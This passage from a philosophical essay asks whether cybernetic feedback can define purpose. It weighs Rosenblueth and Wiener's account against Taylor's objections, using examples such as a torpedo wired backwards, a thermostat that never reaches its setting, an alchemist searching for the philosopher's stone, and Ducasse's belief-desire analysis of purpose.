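where *k* is a positive number that measures how strongly the circuit responds. The minus sign means that the torpedo turns so as to make the angle smaller. The sine is zero at 0 degrees, when the torpedo points at the ship, and also at 180 degrees, when it points directly away and both microphones pick up the same volume. But only the first heading is stable. If a wave knocks the torpedo from 0 to 10 degrees, it turns back to 0. If a wave knocks it from 180 to 170, it keeps turning until it faces the ship.

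Now suppose that a worker at the factory swaps two wires. The rule becomes

rate of turn = +*k* × sin θ

and the two headings trade places. A torpedo that is 10 degrees off the ship's direction turns further away, and goes on turning until the ship is directly behind it. If a wave then knocks it from 180 degrees to 170, it returns to 180.

This torpedo still has negative feedback. Its error grows if the observer measures it from the direction of the ship and shrinks if she measures it from the opposite direction, so whether the feedback counts as positive or negative depends on which heading she treats as the goal. This would support Taylor if the observer were free to choose the goal, but she isn't. Directly away from the ship is the only heading from which the torpedo's errors shrink on both sides, whether or not anyone is observing it.

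### Three answers about the backwards torpedo

One answer is that the torpedo's goal is still to hit ships, because its designers intended that. This explains why we would call the crossed wires a malfunction, since they keep the torpedo from reaching its goal. But it also makes the goal a fact about the designers. Suppose that a second torpedo has the same crossed wires because a saboteur wanted it to avoid ships. The two would behave identically in every test, yet they would have opposite goals, or at least it would be unclear whether the designers' or the saboteur's intention set the second torpedo's goal. A method that examines only behavior could not tell them apart. Clocks and guns also have designers with intentions, so this answer would give them goals too, which Rosenblueth and his coauthors wanted to deny.

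A cybernetician would more naturally say that the goal is the state the circuit tends toward. The goal of both torpedoes is then to head away from ships. Either can still fail, for instance if a strong current sweeps it against a hull, but neither can have the wrong goal, because what the wiring does determines what the goal is. On this view, the worker made a mistake in swapping the wires and the navy didn't get the torpedo it wanted, but the torpedo is working perfectly. Bedau objects to theories of this kind because they have a similar result, treating faulty systems as directed toward the wrong goal.

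Someone could also take the actual outcome as the goal, as Mace's argument would allow. If the torpedo runs out of fuel three kilometers away and sinks, its goal was to sink there. It could not have failed, because wherever it ended up would have been its goal. This is the worst of the answers because it removes the difference between hitting and missing, which is the reason for talking about goals at all.

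Rosenblueth and Wiener's best option is to define a machine's goal as the state its circuit tends toward, because an observer can discover that state and the machine can fail to reach it. They would then have to accept that some machines have goals nobody wanted them to have.

### The machine's own goal

Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have accepted this in 1950. According to Rózsahegyi's (1969) Hungarian study of the cybernetic idea of an "inner goal", *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, they replied that the designer's aims are irrelevant to whether a device is purposeful, because a servomechanism has a goal of its own. The goal of a torpedo that steers by sound is the source of the sound waves. They also allowed for negative goals, so a machine that responds to light may have the goal of either seeking or avoiding light. By the same reasoning, the backwards torpedo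 has the negative goal of avoiding ships.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) had said that reaching a goal is not intrinsic to the performance of a gun. Rózsahegyi clarifies this with the example of a hunting rifle. If someone who knows nothing about rifles pulls the trigger by accident, the rifle works the same way whether the bullet hits an animal or flies into the air, so one can explain what the rifle does without studying the animal. Explaining a target-seeking torpedo does require studying the target, because the target's appearance changes how the whole system operates. An observer can detect this difference in the machines themselves without knowing why anyone built them.

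Rózsahegyi nevertheless sides with Taylor. Her main example is a ship with power steering. A helmsman or an automatic sensor registers the marks that show the ship's route, and the steering wheel turns. One voltage represents the position of the wheel and another the position of the rudder. A comparing unit subtracts one from the other, and the amplified difference drives a motor that moves the rudder. She points out that a ship built on the same principles could respond to the same marks with the opposite sign and turn off the route. The object that sends the signals therefore does not determine how the ship responds to them. She says the inner structure of the mechanism gives the signals their meaning, so the goal must be a relation between the machine and the object.

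So far this agrees with the 1943 definition, in which the goal is a correlation with an object. It also corrects the loose habit of calling the light or the sound source itself the goal. She then asks why the machine's structure produces one relation and not the opposite one. She answers that the relation first existed as an idea in somebody's head, and that the machine carries it out. She concludes that nobody can explain what an automaton's goal is without referring to human aims.

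That conclusion doesn't follow. Human aims explain how the machine came to have its wiring, but an observer can work out what the wiring makes it do without knowing those aims, just as an engineer can find out how much weight an old bridge will bear without knowing who built it or why. The backwards torpedo shows that the two questions are separate, since its designers intended the opposite of what it does. Rózsahegyi has a stronger argument when she says that describing a machine's operation "in itself" always isolates part of a longer human activity. But she grants Rosenblueth and Wiener that human aims are not enough to give a machine a goal either, because the hunting rifle also serves human aims and has no goal of its own.

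Taylor maintained his objection in the rejoinder, relying on Krikorian and Mace. His response is fair against the 1943 definition, because "final condition" leaves the choice of goal open. It is less effective against the example of the torpedo whose goal is the source of the sound. In that case the choice of goal depends on what guides the torpedo, which an observer can check before the torpedo arrives anywhere.

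### Does "may be interpreted" concede the point?

In their 1943 essay, Rosenblueth and colleagues called behavior purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. A critic might say that this settles the matter in Taylor's favor, because interpretation requires an interpreter. At the end of the essay, they again refer to interpretation when they define the error in teleological behavior as the distance from "the final state interpreted as the purpose". They say that restricting the term "teleological" in this way makes it more precise, but the definition still includes an observer's interpretation.

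The concession is smaller than it looks, because interpretations can be mistaken. A doctor may interpret an X-ray as showing a fracture, but the bone is either broken or not. Similarly, someone who interprets the backwards torpedo as directed to the ship will expect it to turn toward the ship, but it will turn away. If "may be interpreted" means that the evidence supports the interpretation, the observer identifies the goal but does not create it. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" probably means something like this, since it denies that the purpose of a voluntary act is a matter of arbitrary interpretation and calls the torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful.

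But Rosenblueth and Wiener never say what evidence would support an interpretation, and for one class of machines it is hard to see what evidence could. They count a machine that someone has set to run into a lamp as purposeful even if it is insensitive to light. If someone moves the lamp, the machine still goes to where the lamp used to be. Nothing in its behavior connects it with the lamp more than with the wall behind the lamp or the floor beneath it. The lamp is the machine's goal only because somebody aimed the machine there. Taylor's charge therefore succeeds for purposeful behavior without feedback, at least in machines. Rosenblueth and Wiener's wording also leaves them open to the charge for machines with feedback, but they could have fixed the wording.

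### Carrying out a purpose and having one

Taylor could accept every experimental result about where a torpedo tends to go and still deny that the tendency is a purpose. The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a reason for denying it in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), where he argued that the cyberneticians had confused carrying out a purpose with having one. A torpedo carries out the purpose of the people who launched it, and better steering only helps it do so. For Jonas, having a purpose requires a concern with the result, which connecting sensors to motors does not supply. He traced that concern to need. An animal must keep acting to stay alive, whereas a machine still exists when someone switches it off.

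A courier who delivers a sealed letter carries out the sender's purpose, though he may not know what the letter is for. His own purpose may be to get paid and go home. If we know only that he found the right house and changed his route when a street was closed, we can't tell which purposes are his. Similarly, we can't conclude from a torpedo's ability to correct its course that the purpose belongs to the torpedo.

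The backwards torpedo is awkward for this way of describing machines, because it does not carry out anyone's purpose. Its makers wanted the opposite of what it does, and by Jonas's standard it has no purpose of its own. Its steering would then have nothing to do with purpose, although it is as orderly as that of a correctly wired torpedo. Jonas could accept that, since he did not think orderly steering made a thing purposeful. A cybernetician would reply that he has changed the subject from what a thing is doing to whether it cares. Jonas has identified something that animals have and torpedoes lack, but whether the word "purpose" requires it is still in dispute.

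### Bedau on interest and value

One could also agree with Taylor and deny that this is a problem. On this view, goals are always observer-relative, meaning that a system has a goal only because people describe it, use it or take an interest in it in a certain way. Bedau considers this view because it would solve the equilibrium problem. The marble in the bowl would have no goal, since nobody cares where it settles.

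He raises three objections to the view that goals depend on human interest. First, it implies that there could be no goal-directed systems without human beings. Second, people take no interest in most of the goals that exist, and there are surely forms of life that nobody will ever discover, whose goals nobody could care about. Third, people can take an interest in something that has no goal. Someone may care a great deal whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl, but this doesn't make the marble any more goal-directed.

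The objections about a world without humans and about undiscovered life are convincing for organisms, since a woodpecker would hunt for grubs even if there were no people. But these objections don't count against Taylor, whose charge concerned inanimate things. Without people there would be no torpedoes, and it is not absurd to say that there would be no torpedo goals either. The example of the marble that someone cares about is a better objection to Taylor's charge, because it shows that interest alone cannot give even a lifeless thing a goal.

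Bedau tests his proposal that value is what the marble lacks by adding a benefit in two imagined cases. In one, a creature has an organ of balance made of something like a marble in a bowl, and it keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. In the other, people measure how stable a surface is by putting an ordinary marble and bowl on it. The marble moves exactly as before, but it now has a function and belongs to a system with a goal, because its movement benefits the creature or the people. Bedau infers that value is at least part of what was missing.

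One thing is good for another, in his sense, if the second has interests of its own, which do not depend on how any third party values it, and the first promotes those interests or is part of them. No one has to regard the result as valuable. Water is good for a plant, which can be better or worse off although it has no attitudes. Water also sustains the whirlpool in a draining bathtub, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, which has no interests.

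This might make goals depend on the observer again. Some philosophers hold that people project value onto the world, and if they are right, people might project goals onto it as well. Bedau allows for this. He claims only that goals and values go together, so anyone who thinks values are objective should think the same of goals. He adds that he isn't talking about moral values. One can find out whether a plant is healthy, for example, by examining it.

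If a goal required an actual benefit, the backwards torpedo would have no goal, because it is of no use to the navy. Bedau says in a note that the benefit need not be actual, and that it can be enough for an appropriate person to have believed or intended that the behavior would be of value. The torpedo's goal can then be to hit ships, as its makers intended, and it can count as defective. This matches how people talk about broken machines, but it also means accepting most of what Taylor said, because a machine's goal now depends on human intentions, even though a woodpecker's does not.

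A defender of feedback has a good reply to the example of the organ. The creature presumably keeps its balance by using the marble's position to correct its posture. If so, the marble became part of a feedback loop at the same time as it acquired a value, and either change could explain the difference. Bedau anticipates part of this reply. He argues that putting the marble inside a larger and more complex system can't be enough, because a solar system can contain a simple equilibrium system although neither has a goal. But nothing in a solar system measures an error and uses the result to correct what it does, so the example doesn't count against someone who thinks that error correction is what matters.

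A better test would keep the feedback and remove the value. Suppose the backwards torpedo is still running after the navy that ordered it has ceased to exist, and no one gains anything from its movements. A ship approaches, and the torpedo turns away. The defender can say that it turned in order to avoid the ship, and can use this description to predict what it will do when the next ship comes. Bedau would have to say either that it has no goal or that its goal is still to hit ships because its makers once intended that, and neither would help anyone predict its course. The defender does have to accept that the torpedo is not defective by any standard of its own, since its wires are backwards only by the standard of the people who wanted them the other way round.

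## Can feedback explain the search for something that is not there?

A torpedo that steers by sound can avoid a ship only if a ship is there, because otherwise its microphones pick up nothing for the circuit to act on. But people often look for things that are nowhere near them, and sometimes for things that do not exist. Taylor used such searches to argue that feedback is not necessary for purpose.

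### The philosopher's stone

In Taylor's example, as Rózsahegyi reports it, a man does everything in his power to find the philosopher's stone, the substance that alchemists hoped would turn common metals into gold. His behavior is plainly purposeful, but the stone does not exist, so it cannot send him light, sound or any other signal. Purposeful behavior therefore does not always need signals from its goal.

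Rosenblueth and Wiener could sensibly give up only the premise about signals, but they had committed themselves to it in 1943. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that nothing reaches a goal unless signals from that goal guide it at some stage, and for this reason they thought that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback. Even if the reason is true, it doesn't support the conclusion, because it concerns only what is needed to reach a goal, and purposeful behavior includes attempts that fail, as the alchemist's must.

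Their definition of "purposeful" is easier to defend than this remark. Behavior is purposeful under the definition if someone may interpret it as directed to a final condition, even if that condition never comes about. An observer may well interpret the alchemist's work as directed to having the stone in his hand. The definition describes the final condition as a correlation with "another object or event", and a strict reader could insist that the other object has to exist. But they could have said, without giving up much, that the object need only exist if the behavior succeeds.

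The search for the philosopher's stone is harder to fit into the narrower class of behavior guided by feedback. An alchemist watches the color in his flask, adds sulfur, and lowers the fire when the mixture boils too hard, so he corrects himself constantly. But none of these corrections responds to a signal from the stone, because the stone does not exist. By the 1943 classification, his search is therefore non-feedback behavior, in the same class as a snake's strike, which the snake does not correct once it has begun. One could answer that each step has a small goal of its own, such as the right color, and gets feedback from that. This explains how he keeps the fire at the right heat, but not the purpose of keeping it hot.

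The objection also depends on the wording of the 1943 paper. The search for the philosopher's stone is a problem for feedback only if the signals have to come from the goal, as Rosenblueth and his coauthors said they did. Taylor's looser paraphrase of negative feedback leaves out the goal, so an alchemist who lowers the fire satisfies it even though the stone does not exist.

### Matches on a dark shelf

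Most searches are for things that exist but are somewhere else. Suppose a man gropes along a dark shelf for matches that his wife has moved to the kitchen. The matches send him no signals now, but they did yesterday, when he saw them on the shelf, and Rosenblueth and colleagues require signals from the goal only "at some time". *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* similarly holds that people who find their misplaced car keys have a clear goal, but that past experience guides them rather than any future event.

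That seems right about what moves the man's hand, but it stretches the idea of a signal from the goal. He cannot learn from yesterday's light how far his hand is from the matches today, and he would reach for the same places if the matches were in the kitchen or the garden. If he had never seen matches on the shelf and only assumed that people keep them there, he would search in the same way without ever having received a signal from the matches.

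So memory helps explain the search for a lost thing, but only by replacing the thing with a record of it. The alchemist has no such record of the philosopher's stone, since nobody has ever seen one, including the people who wrote the books that describe it.

### Acts too quick to correct

A critic could also use the strike of the snake to argue that feedback is unnecessary. Rosenblueth and colleagues, who add the example of a frog catching a fly, think that such movements are too fast for the eye to guide. An impulse would have to arise in the retina, travel to the central nervous system and set off further impulses to the muscles in time to change the movement. If that trip took a tenth of a second and the strike took less, anything the eye picked up during the strike would arrive too late.

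Such a strike can be purposeful, even if all purposeful behavior requires negative feedback, provided that the sight that triggers the strike counts as feedback. Engineers would not call it that. The snake uses the frog's position to aim, but nothing that happens during the strike alters it. If the frog hops five centimeters to the left during the strike, the snake still goes to where the frog was, whereas a target-seeking torpedo would turn left.

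It would be better to consider a longer stretch of behavior than to change the meaning of the word. Before it strikes, a snake may turn its head until it faces the frog, and the sight of the frog can correct this movement. If the snake misses, it may aim differently and strike again. A whole hunt can therefore contain feedback even though no single strike does. The phrase "may be considered" allows this reading, although the paper does not state it.

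One problem with this reading is that whether the strike belongs to a feedback process now depends on when the observer starts and stops watching. The reading also fails for some hunts. A snake that is already facing the frog and kills it at the first attempt gets no correction at any stage, yet it strikes at the frog as purposefully as a snake that had to turn its head.

The essay's own example of the snake shows that feedback in the engineers' sense is not necessary for purpose. If a single signal beforehand counts as feedback, the snake is no longer a counterexample. A critic would then need a goal that never sends a signal, such as the philosopher's stone.

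### A reply that kept to present objects

Rosenblueth and Wiener begin their 1950 reply with a list of Taylor's criticisms that omits the problem of absent goals. Rózsahegyi discusses Taylor's example of the stone and offers her own answer to it, but cites none from Rosenblueth and Wiener.

In the examples she does report from the reply, the goal is always present, whether it is the source of sound that a torpedo seeks or the rabbit that a mechanical dog chases. These examples make the problem of absent goals worse, since they suggest that the goal simply *is* the thing that sends the signals.

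The philosopher Israel Scheffler took up this difficulty in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959) and again in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). As Rózsahegyi summarizes the later book, the cyberneticians had given the goal two incompatible roles, as the final state to which behavior is directed and as the source of the signals that steer the behavior. The final state comes later than the behavior, so it cannot steer it. When the torpedo is still a kilometer away, the collision has not happened and cannot send it signals. Only the ship can do that, so on this account the goal has to be the ship, which exists throughout, and not the hit.

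If the goal has to exist throughout, behavior with a missing goal-object has no goal. Scheffler's example is a person who aims to become humbler from day to day. There is no object to look for, not even an imaginary one, because success would be a change in the person. This example is harder to dismiss than the search for the philosopher's stone, because a person who wants to be humbler need not be confused about anything. Someone might say that the alchemist is confused about what the world contains, and that confused purposes are a special case.

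According to Rózsahegyi, Taylor took such cases to show that the new concept of purpose was of doubtful use. Scheffler concluded that the cybernetic categories describe and explain some purposeful behavior but not all of it. They mostly work for machines and living things alike when there is a goal-object, but not when there is none. The examples support Scheffler's conclusion better than Taylor's, because a theory can be useful without covering every case. But Scheffler's conclusion still undermines an important claim from 1943. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" claimed that one uniform analysis applies to machines and organisms "regardless of the complexity of the behavior", yet the analysis fails for looking for something that isn't there, which is not very complex behavior.

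Rózsahegyi thinks that both critics are misguided. In her view, the internal purposiveness of cybernetics is a special principle for self-regulating machines, and people arrive at it by leaving out much of human activity. Human purposes without a goal-object therefore do not contradict it. They show only that one should explain the purposes of machines from human purposes, and not the other way round. This is a reasonable defense of engineers who use the principle to build things, but a poor defense of the 1943 essay, which puts the man lifting a glass and the torpedo under one definition.

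### One act, several goals

Scheffler also raised the difficulty that the same behavior may fit several goals. Taylor had made a related point about the car that follows a man along a road. In Rózsahegyi's report of it, the car may get closer and even hit the man, but its behavior does not show whether the driver meant to run him down, meant only to frighten him, or could not stop because the brakes failed.

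When the possible goals are objects, an observer can often find out which one is the goal by moving them, as she could with the torpedo's ship and the buoy. She cannot move an object that is absent. Suppose a woman searches one kitchen drawer after another. She may want matches or string, and if the kitchen contains neither, she will open the same drawers in either case and end up with nothing.

The observer can still supply what is missing. She puts a ball of string in the third drawer and a box of matches in the fourth. If the woman passes over the string, takes the matches and stops looking, that is good evidence that she wanted matches.

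Nobody can do this for the alchemist. At best, an observer could offer him various stones and powders and record which ones he rejects. After enough trials, the observer might know his tests for the philosopher's stone quite well, for instance that it must be heavy and red and must turn lead yellow. But none of this knowledge comes from the stone. The trials reveal a standard the alchemist already has, and a defender of feedback could try making that standard the goal.

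### Moving the goal inside

Control theorists call a standard of this kind a setpoint, or reference signal, which is the value with which a controller compares what it senses. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* had misled a generation of life scientists about it. The diagram shows an "input" entering a subtractor along with the feedback. Readers who studied the senses naturally took this input to be a stimulus from the surroundings, but Powers pointed out that it is the reference signal. Engineers draw it as coming from outside because people must be able to set the machines they use. In an organism, he held, internal processes set it, and he wrote that "Another name for a natural reference signal is purpose."

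This would resolve Scheffler's dilemma, because a stored value exists at the same time as the behavior it helps to steer. Signals do not have to come from the future final state or from the goal-object. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter on Powers's theory, illustrates this with a car's cruise control. The driver presses a button at 65 miles per hour, and the system keeps that speed as its reference. If the car reaches 70, the comparator registers that it is going 5 too fast and the throttle reduces the fuel. The system senses only the car's speed, not hills, headwinds or a heavy trailer, and acts on the difference between that speed and the stored one.

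Powers also has an example in which the object is present but does not fix the goal. In a common experiment, a person uses a control to hold a moving marker on a screen next to a fixed mark. He could instead keep the marker a steady distance to one side, just as a pilot who wants to lose altitude could hold the artificial horizon above the center line. The experimenter would then record an error, but the person would be seeing exactly what he wanted to see. Experimenters avoid this by telling people where to hold the marker, and Powers complains that their analysis then omits the person's own ability to set the reference. If he is right, it was a mistake to identify the goal with the goal-object even when the object is in plain view.

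Rózsahegyi had come close to the same idea in 1969. She says the goal-object has two roles in simple servomechanisms. It is something in the surroundings that the machine is related to, and it supplies signals of a fixed value that represent the final state. She thinks the object matters only as a carrier of those values, so she calls the reference signal the machine's internal goal. Something else could presumably carry the values if the object were missing.

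### A thermostat that never reaches 20 degrees

Suppose that someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees in a cold house, where the heater can warm the room only to 15. The controller works with

error = 20 − room temperature

and keeps the heater on as long as the error is above zero. Let the room start at 5 degrees and, with the heater running, cover half of the remaining distance to 15 every hour. After one hour it is at 10 degrees, after two at 12.5, after three at 13.75. The error falls from 15 to 10, then to 7.5 and 6.25, but it never gets below 5, so the heater never switches off.

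The room in that house may never reach 20 degrees. The setting still affects what the heater does, because a thermostat set to 12 would have switched it off before the end of the second hour. A controller can therefore work toward a state that never comes about, and Scheffler's point that the final state cannot steer the behavior does not count against this.

In this example, an observer who sees the room settle at 15 degrees might mistake that for the goal. But if she brings in a second heater, the room warms past 15, and the thermostat turns its own heater off only at 20. Like the matches in the drawer, the extra heat supplies what was missing and reveals the goal, which is 20 degrees.

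### From a shortfall to a search

The thermostat in a cold room and the man who finds no matches on the dark shelf seem alike, because each has a standard and keeps acting while it is unmet. But the thermostat measures *how much* warmth is missing, and this matters a great deal for feedback.

The man's comparison, at least in its simplest form, has only two results. Let the error be 1 when there are no matches under his hand and 0 when there are. As he feels along an empty shelf, the error stays at 1. It would not shrink even if he were getting closer to some matches, so he cannot use it to decide whether to reach left or right. It keeps him searching and would stop him if he succeeded. A torpedo with a signal like that could detect whether it had hit the ship but could not use the signal to steer toward it.

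Something else has to direct the search. The man remembers which part of the shelf he has already felt, and he expects matches to be near the candles. Powers's theory can account for some of this because he arranges control systems in a hierarchy, which is meant to explain where the settings of living systems come from. One might say that the wish for light sets the standard "matches in hand", which in turn sets the next position for the hand to reach. The lowest of these systems uses negative feedback, since the man feels the edge of the shelf and keeps his hand on it, but this feedback guides his hand along the shelf and not to the matches.

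A computer that looks for a name in a list is a clearer case. It holds the name in memory and compares it with each entry until it finds a match or reaches the end. If the name isn't on the list, the computer has searched for something absent without receiving a signal from it, so Taylor's example doesn't prove that machines can't search for missing things. But the computer doesn't use its mismatches to get closer to the name. It uses a stored description, a comparison and a rule for what to try next, and only the comparison is also part of a feedback loop. The program can also stop at the end of the list, whereas the simple thermostat would keep running its heater while the window was open.

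A stored description works less well when the search is for one particular thing. Any matches would satisfy the man at the shelf. But suppose he is looking for his grandmother's ring, and someone has left an exact copy on the shelf. He picks it up, his standard is met, and he stops. The setpoint account implies that he has reached his goal, but when he learns about the copy he will say he made a mistake. One can add further tests, such as a scratch on the inside, but a good enough copy would pass those too. What makes the ring his grandmother's is its history, and no value that he compares with his present sensations contains that history. A defender could reply that the man also has a higher standard, having the real ring, and that he falls short of it again when he learns about the copy. This reply accounts for his behavior, but "the real ring" refers to a particular object in the world,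 and the defender still has to explain how a signal in the brain can refer to that object.

Unlike the ring, the philosopher's stone never existed, so the setpoint cannot get its meaning from contact with the stone and must describe it instead. Such a setpoint resembles a belief about what would count as success, which is close to what Taylor thought purpose involves.

The feedback definition can accommodate Scheffler's humble person fairly easily, because control theory does not require a setpoint to be a fixed state. A controller can regulate a rate of change, as when an autopilot holds a steady climb. "Humbler than yesterday" could be a standard of this kind, with each day's result setting the next day's minimum. This standard needs no goal-object or final condition, but it does need something that measures humility, and people are known to be bad at measuring their own.

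### What an observer may look at

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) left the internal structure of objects out of its method. It mentioned structure when discussing limits on behavior, suggesting for instance that the nervous system of a rat or dog is probably too simple for third-order or fourth-order prediction, but it did not use structure to define purpose. Rózsahegyi quotes the 1950 reply as still insisting that one recognizes purpose from the nature of the act, not by examining the structure of the acting object and speculating about it. A setpoint seems to be just the kind of internal part that Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted to do without.

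Powers's method suggests a compromise. He treats the organism only as a connection between physical quantities that affect it and physical quantities that it affects. He leaves the form of this connection open, so it may include a constant term that can change over time, and he says this term will become observable evidence of an inner purpose. The observer can infer the setting without opening the organism up, by disturbing what it senses and seeing which value it restores, as she did with the second heater.

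Rosenblueth and Wiener could have accepted this without breaking their rule, since it uses only inputs and outputs. It also fits the fact that controllers with very different insides can have the same setting. One thermostat may store the number 20 in a memory chip, while another may contain a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and breaks the circuit at 20 degrees. No part of the second thermostat stores a number, but the two can behave identically from the outside, and it would be odd to say that only the one with the chip has a goal.

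But if a setpoint is just the value that a system restores after a disturbance, the marble in the bowl has one too: the lowest point. An observer can infer it by flicking the marble and watching it return, as easily as she can infer a thermostat's setpoint. Requiring active behavior would exclude the marble, but by 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener no longer required it for all purposeful behavior. The obvious reason to exclude the marble is that it has no comparator, but finding that out requires looking at what the marble is made of and how it works.

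## What did each side think purpose was?

In their 1950 reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener tried to show that an observer does not need to look inside an object. They described a car that chases a man along a road, controlled either by a human driver or by mechanical sense organs and controls. They asked what important difference this makes to the analysis of the car's behavior, and plainly expected the answer to be none.

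### The car with and without a driver

As with Wiener's wartime gun and its gun-pointer, the same mathematics can cover the human being and the machine. A simple equation for both versions of the car would be

rate of turn = −*k* × angle a moment ago

The angle is between the car's heading and the direction of the man, and *k* measures how sharply the steering responds. A person may need a quarter of a second to react and the controls only a twentieth, and *k* may differ too, but the same equation describes both. If the man dodges to the left, both cars turn left after him, so the two versions respond alike to what he does as well as sharing a path.

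However, a car with a driver is ordinarily something the driver uses. By the standard that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow applied to guns in 1943, the driven car has no purpose either, because the purpose is the driver's and the car is his weapon. The two versions match only if the driver counts as part of the object under study, which the 1943 method allows. But then the example compares a man in a car with a set of controls in a car, and Taylor disputed whether those two have the same purpose.

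In answer, Taylor raised the cases of a driver who wants to kill a man, one who wants only to frighten him, and one whose brakes have failed. An observer could tell these cases apart on a test track. A car with failed brakes won't swerve after a man who jumps aside, and a driver who only wants to frighten him will turn away at the last moment. If the controls were mechanical, repeated trials would settle the matter, because the circuits would stay the same. But a driver's intention may change between trials, especially if he knows he is being tested. The trials would show what he tends to do, but not what he meant to do on one occasion, which is what a court wants to know.

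The example therefore shows that one description can cover the steering in both versions. It shows the same purpose in both only if purpose consists in such steering, which is the definition Rosenblueth and Wiener were defending.

### One method for people and machines

The example reflects a broader view that scientists should study people and machines by the same methods. This view does not imply that people are machines, just as weighing a person and a side of beef on the same scales does not imply that they are the same kind of thing. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the 1943 essay "erased the difference between machines, animals, and, indeed, humans". This is true of the essay's analysis of purpose, which covered everything from servomechanisms to intentional action, but it overstates how alike Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought people and machines were, since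 they granted that organisms and machines differ deeply in structure.

The match between purpose tremor and an overcorrecting rudder supported the claim about method. Someone who insisted on studying arms and rudders by separate methods would probably not have looked for that match. A critic who wants to reject the shared method should be able to say what it has missed, and a general remark that people are special is not enough.

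The butcher's scales can weigh both him and the beef, but that doesn't show that weight is all there is to either. Likewise, if an observer applies one method to both cars and gets the same result, the purposes may be the same, or the method may be unable to detect how they differ. To rule out the second possibility, Rosenblueth and Wiener also needed to assume that purpose includes nothing the method can't detect.

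They came close to stating it when they remarked, in a passage Rózsahegyi quotes, that one recognizes purpose from the nature of the act. The remark describes how we recognize purpose, which is easily confused with what purpose is. A doctor recognizes measles from the rash, but measles is an infection that the patient has before the rash appears. Someone who thinks that purpose is a state of mind can agree that we recognize it in other people from what they do.

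### Taylor's own account

According to Rózsahegyi, Taylor thought the cyberneticians' difficulties came from one basic mistake, treating purposefulness as a category of behavior. He argued that because the same behavior can go with different goals or with none, purpose must also involve a desire and a belief about the future, which the agent must have before acting. On his account, a person acts purposefully when they want something to happen and behave in a way they believe will help bring it about.

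This account distinguishes the drivers correctly. One wants the man dead and believes that steering at him will kill him, while another wants him frightened and believes that a near miss will do it. The driver whose brakes have failed may only want to stop, so running into the man is not his purpose, even if his car leaves the same tracks. The account also works when the goal-object is missing, since a man can want the philosopher's stone, which does not exist, and believe that heating sulfur will help him make it.

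Yet behavior, desire and belief are not quite enough for purpose. Suppose a driver wants to run down his rival and believes he could do so by pressing the accelerator, but has no intention of doing it. A wasp stings him, his foot stamps on the pedal, and he kills the rival. He wanted this result and believed the movement would produce it, but he didn't make the movement on purpose, because neither the desire nor the belief caused it.

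### What Taylor took from Ducasse

Taylor acknowledged that C. J. Ducasse's 1926 paper, *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*, had suggested his analysis. The paper lists three elements of purpose: a belief that one thing will bring about or is needed for another, a desire for that other thing, and an act caused by the belief and the desire together. The wasp example lacks the third element, because the victim has the belief and the desire but the wasp caused the movement.

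Ducasse reached this definition by asking what an explanation is. We can explain an apple's fall by supposing that a boy shook the tree, because we already know that shaking trees brings down ripe apples. What we suppose must be sufficient for the result under a known law. Another law is that a plant lives only if it has moisture. If we know that a plant will live, we can infer that it has moisture, but its future life doesn't explain how the moisture got there. Ducasse says a "methodological Devil" then whispers that some intelligence must have wanted the plant to live and known what it needed.

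Sometimes the Devil is right, because there was a gardener. The explanation then depends on another law, that an agent who wants one thing and believes it depends on doing a second thing is likely to do the second. The plant's need for water appears in this explanation only as something the gardener believes, so the explanation still works if the plant dies overnight or was plastic all along.

Rosenblueth and his colleagues removed backward causation by separating purpose from causation altogether. For Ducasse, however, "he watered it in order to keep it alive" gives the cause of the watering, which is a desire and a belief the gardener already had. Ducasse is closer to the ordinary use of "purpose", because people who ask what someone did a thing for usually want an explanation.

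He also insisted on independent evidence that an agent with the desires in question exists. He told of a pious man who noticed that all the soldiers in a hospital ward had wounds in non-vital organs and took this as proof of God's mercy, overlooking the soldiers in the graveyard who had died of wounds in vital organs. Without such evidence, we have to weigh a purposive explanation against mechanical ones, including evolutionary ones, on the usual grounds of simplicity and probability.

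### A tank, a squirrel and a prospector

Ducasse had already considered a feedback device, a water tank with a ball float. When someone draws water, the ball sinks and opens the intake pipe, and the water returns to its old level. *The Engineering of Purpose* introduces feedback control with the same mechanism, in a flush toilet, and points out that the valve in a sense closes itself, because opening it makes the water rise and shut it. Ducasse would have agreed with every step of that description. He denied only that it describes a purpose, since "automatism is one thing and purposiveness another". He thought people call the restored level an end because they have an interest in it themselves. Taylor later made the same objection about the torpedo, that its goal is relative to the observer.

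His other two examples come from Stevenson Smith's 1914 paper on regulation. A prospector who digs for gold wants to find some and believes that digging will probably turn it up, so his act is purposive. Ducasse thinks that when a squirrel stores nuts, it neither wants to avoid starving next winter nor believes that the nuts will save it, so he concludes that its act isn't purposive.

The verdict on the squirrel goes too far. Even if the squirrel has no thought of winter, it may want to get this nut into this hole, and expect the nut to stay there when it covers the hole with earth. Ducasse shows only that surviving the winter is not the squirrel's purpose, and the squirrel may still have a more immediate one. His definition allows for this, since it ties an act to whatever the agent wants and believes, and an act may also serve an end the agent knows nothing about.

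Ducasse also conceded that it makes no essential difference whether one describes belief and desire in terms of consciousness or of neurons and nerve currents. If they are particular types of neural mechanism, an act is purposive when those mechanisms produce it. A teleological explanation and a mechanical one can therefore both be true of the same act. If Taylor's account follows Ducasse in this, it doesn't require a soul or a gap in the laws of physics, but it also can't exclude a machine merely for being a machine. The question is then which mechanisms amount to believing and wanting, and whether anything made of metal could have them.

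### The man whose chair collapses

People rarely go through their beliefs before they act. Someone lifting a glass doesn't think that raising the arm will bring the water nearer. Taylor allowed for this in a note to the rejoinder. He wrote that a man whose chair collapses under him may have believed it would hold him without having thought about the chair, and added that similar remarks apply to desire.

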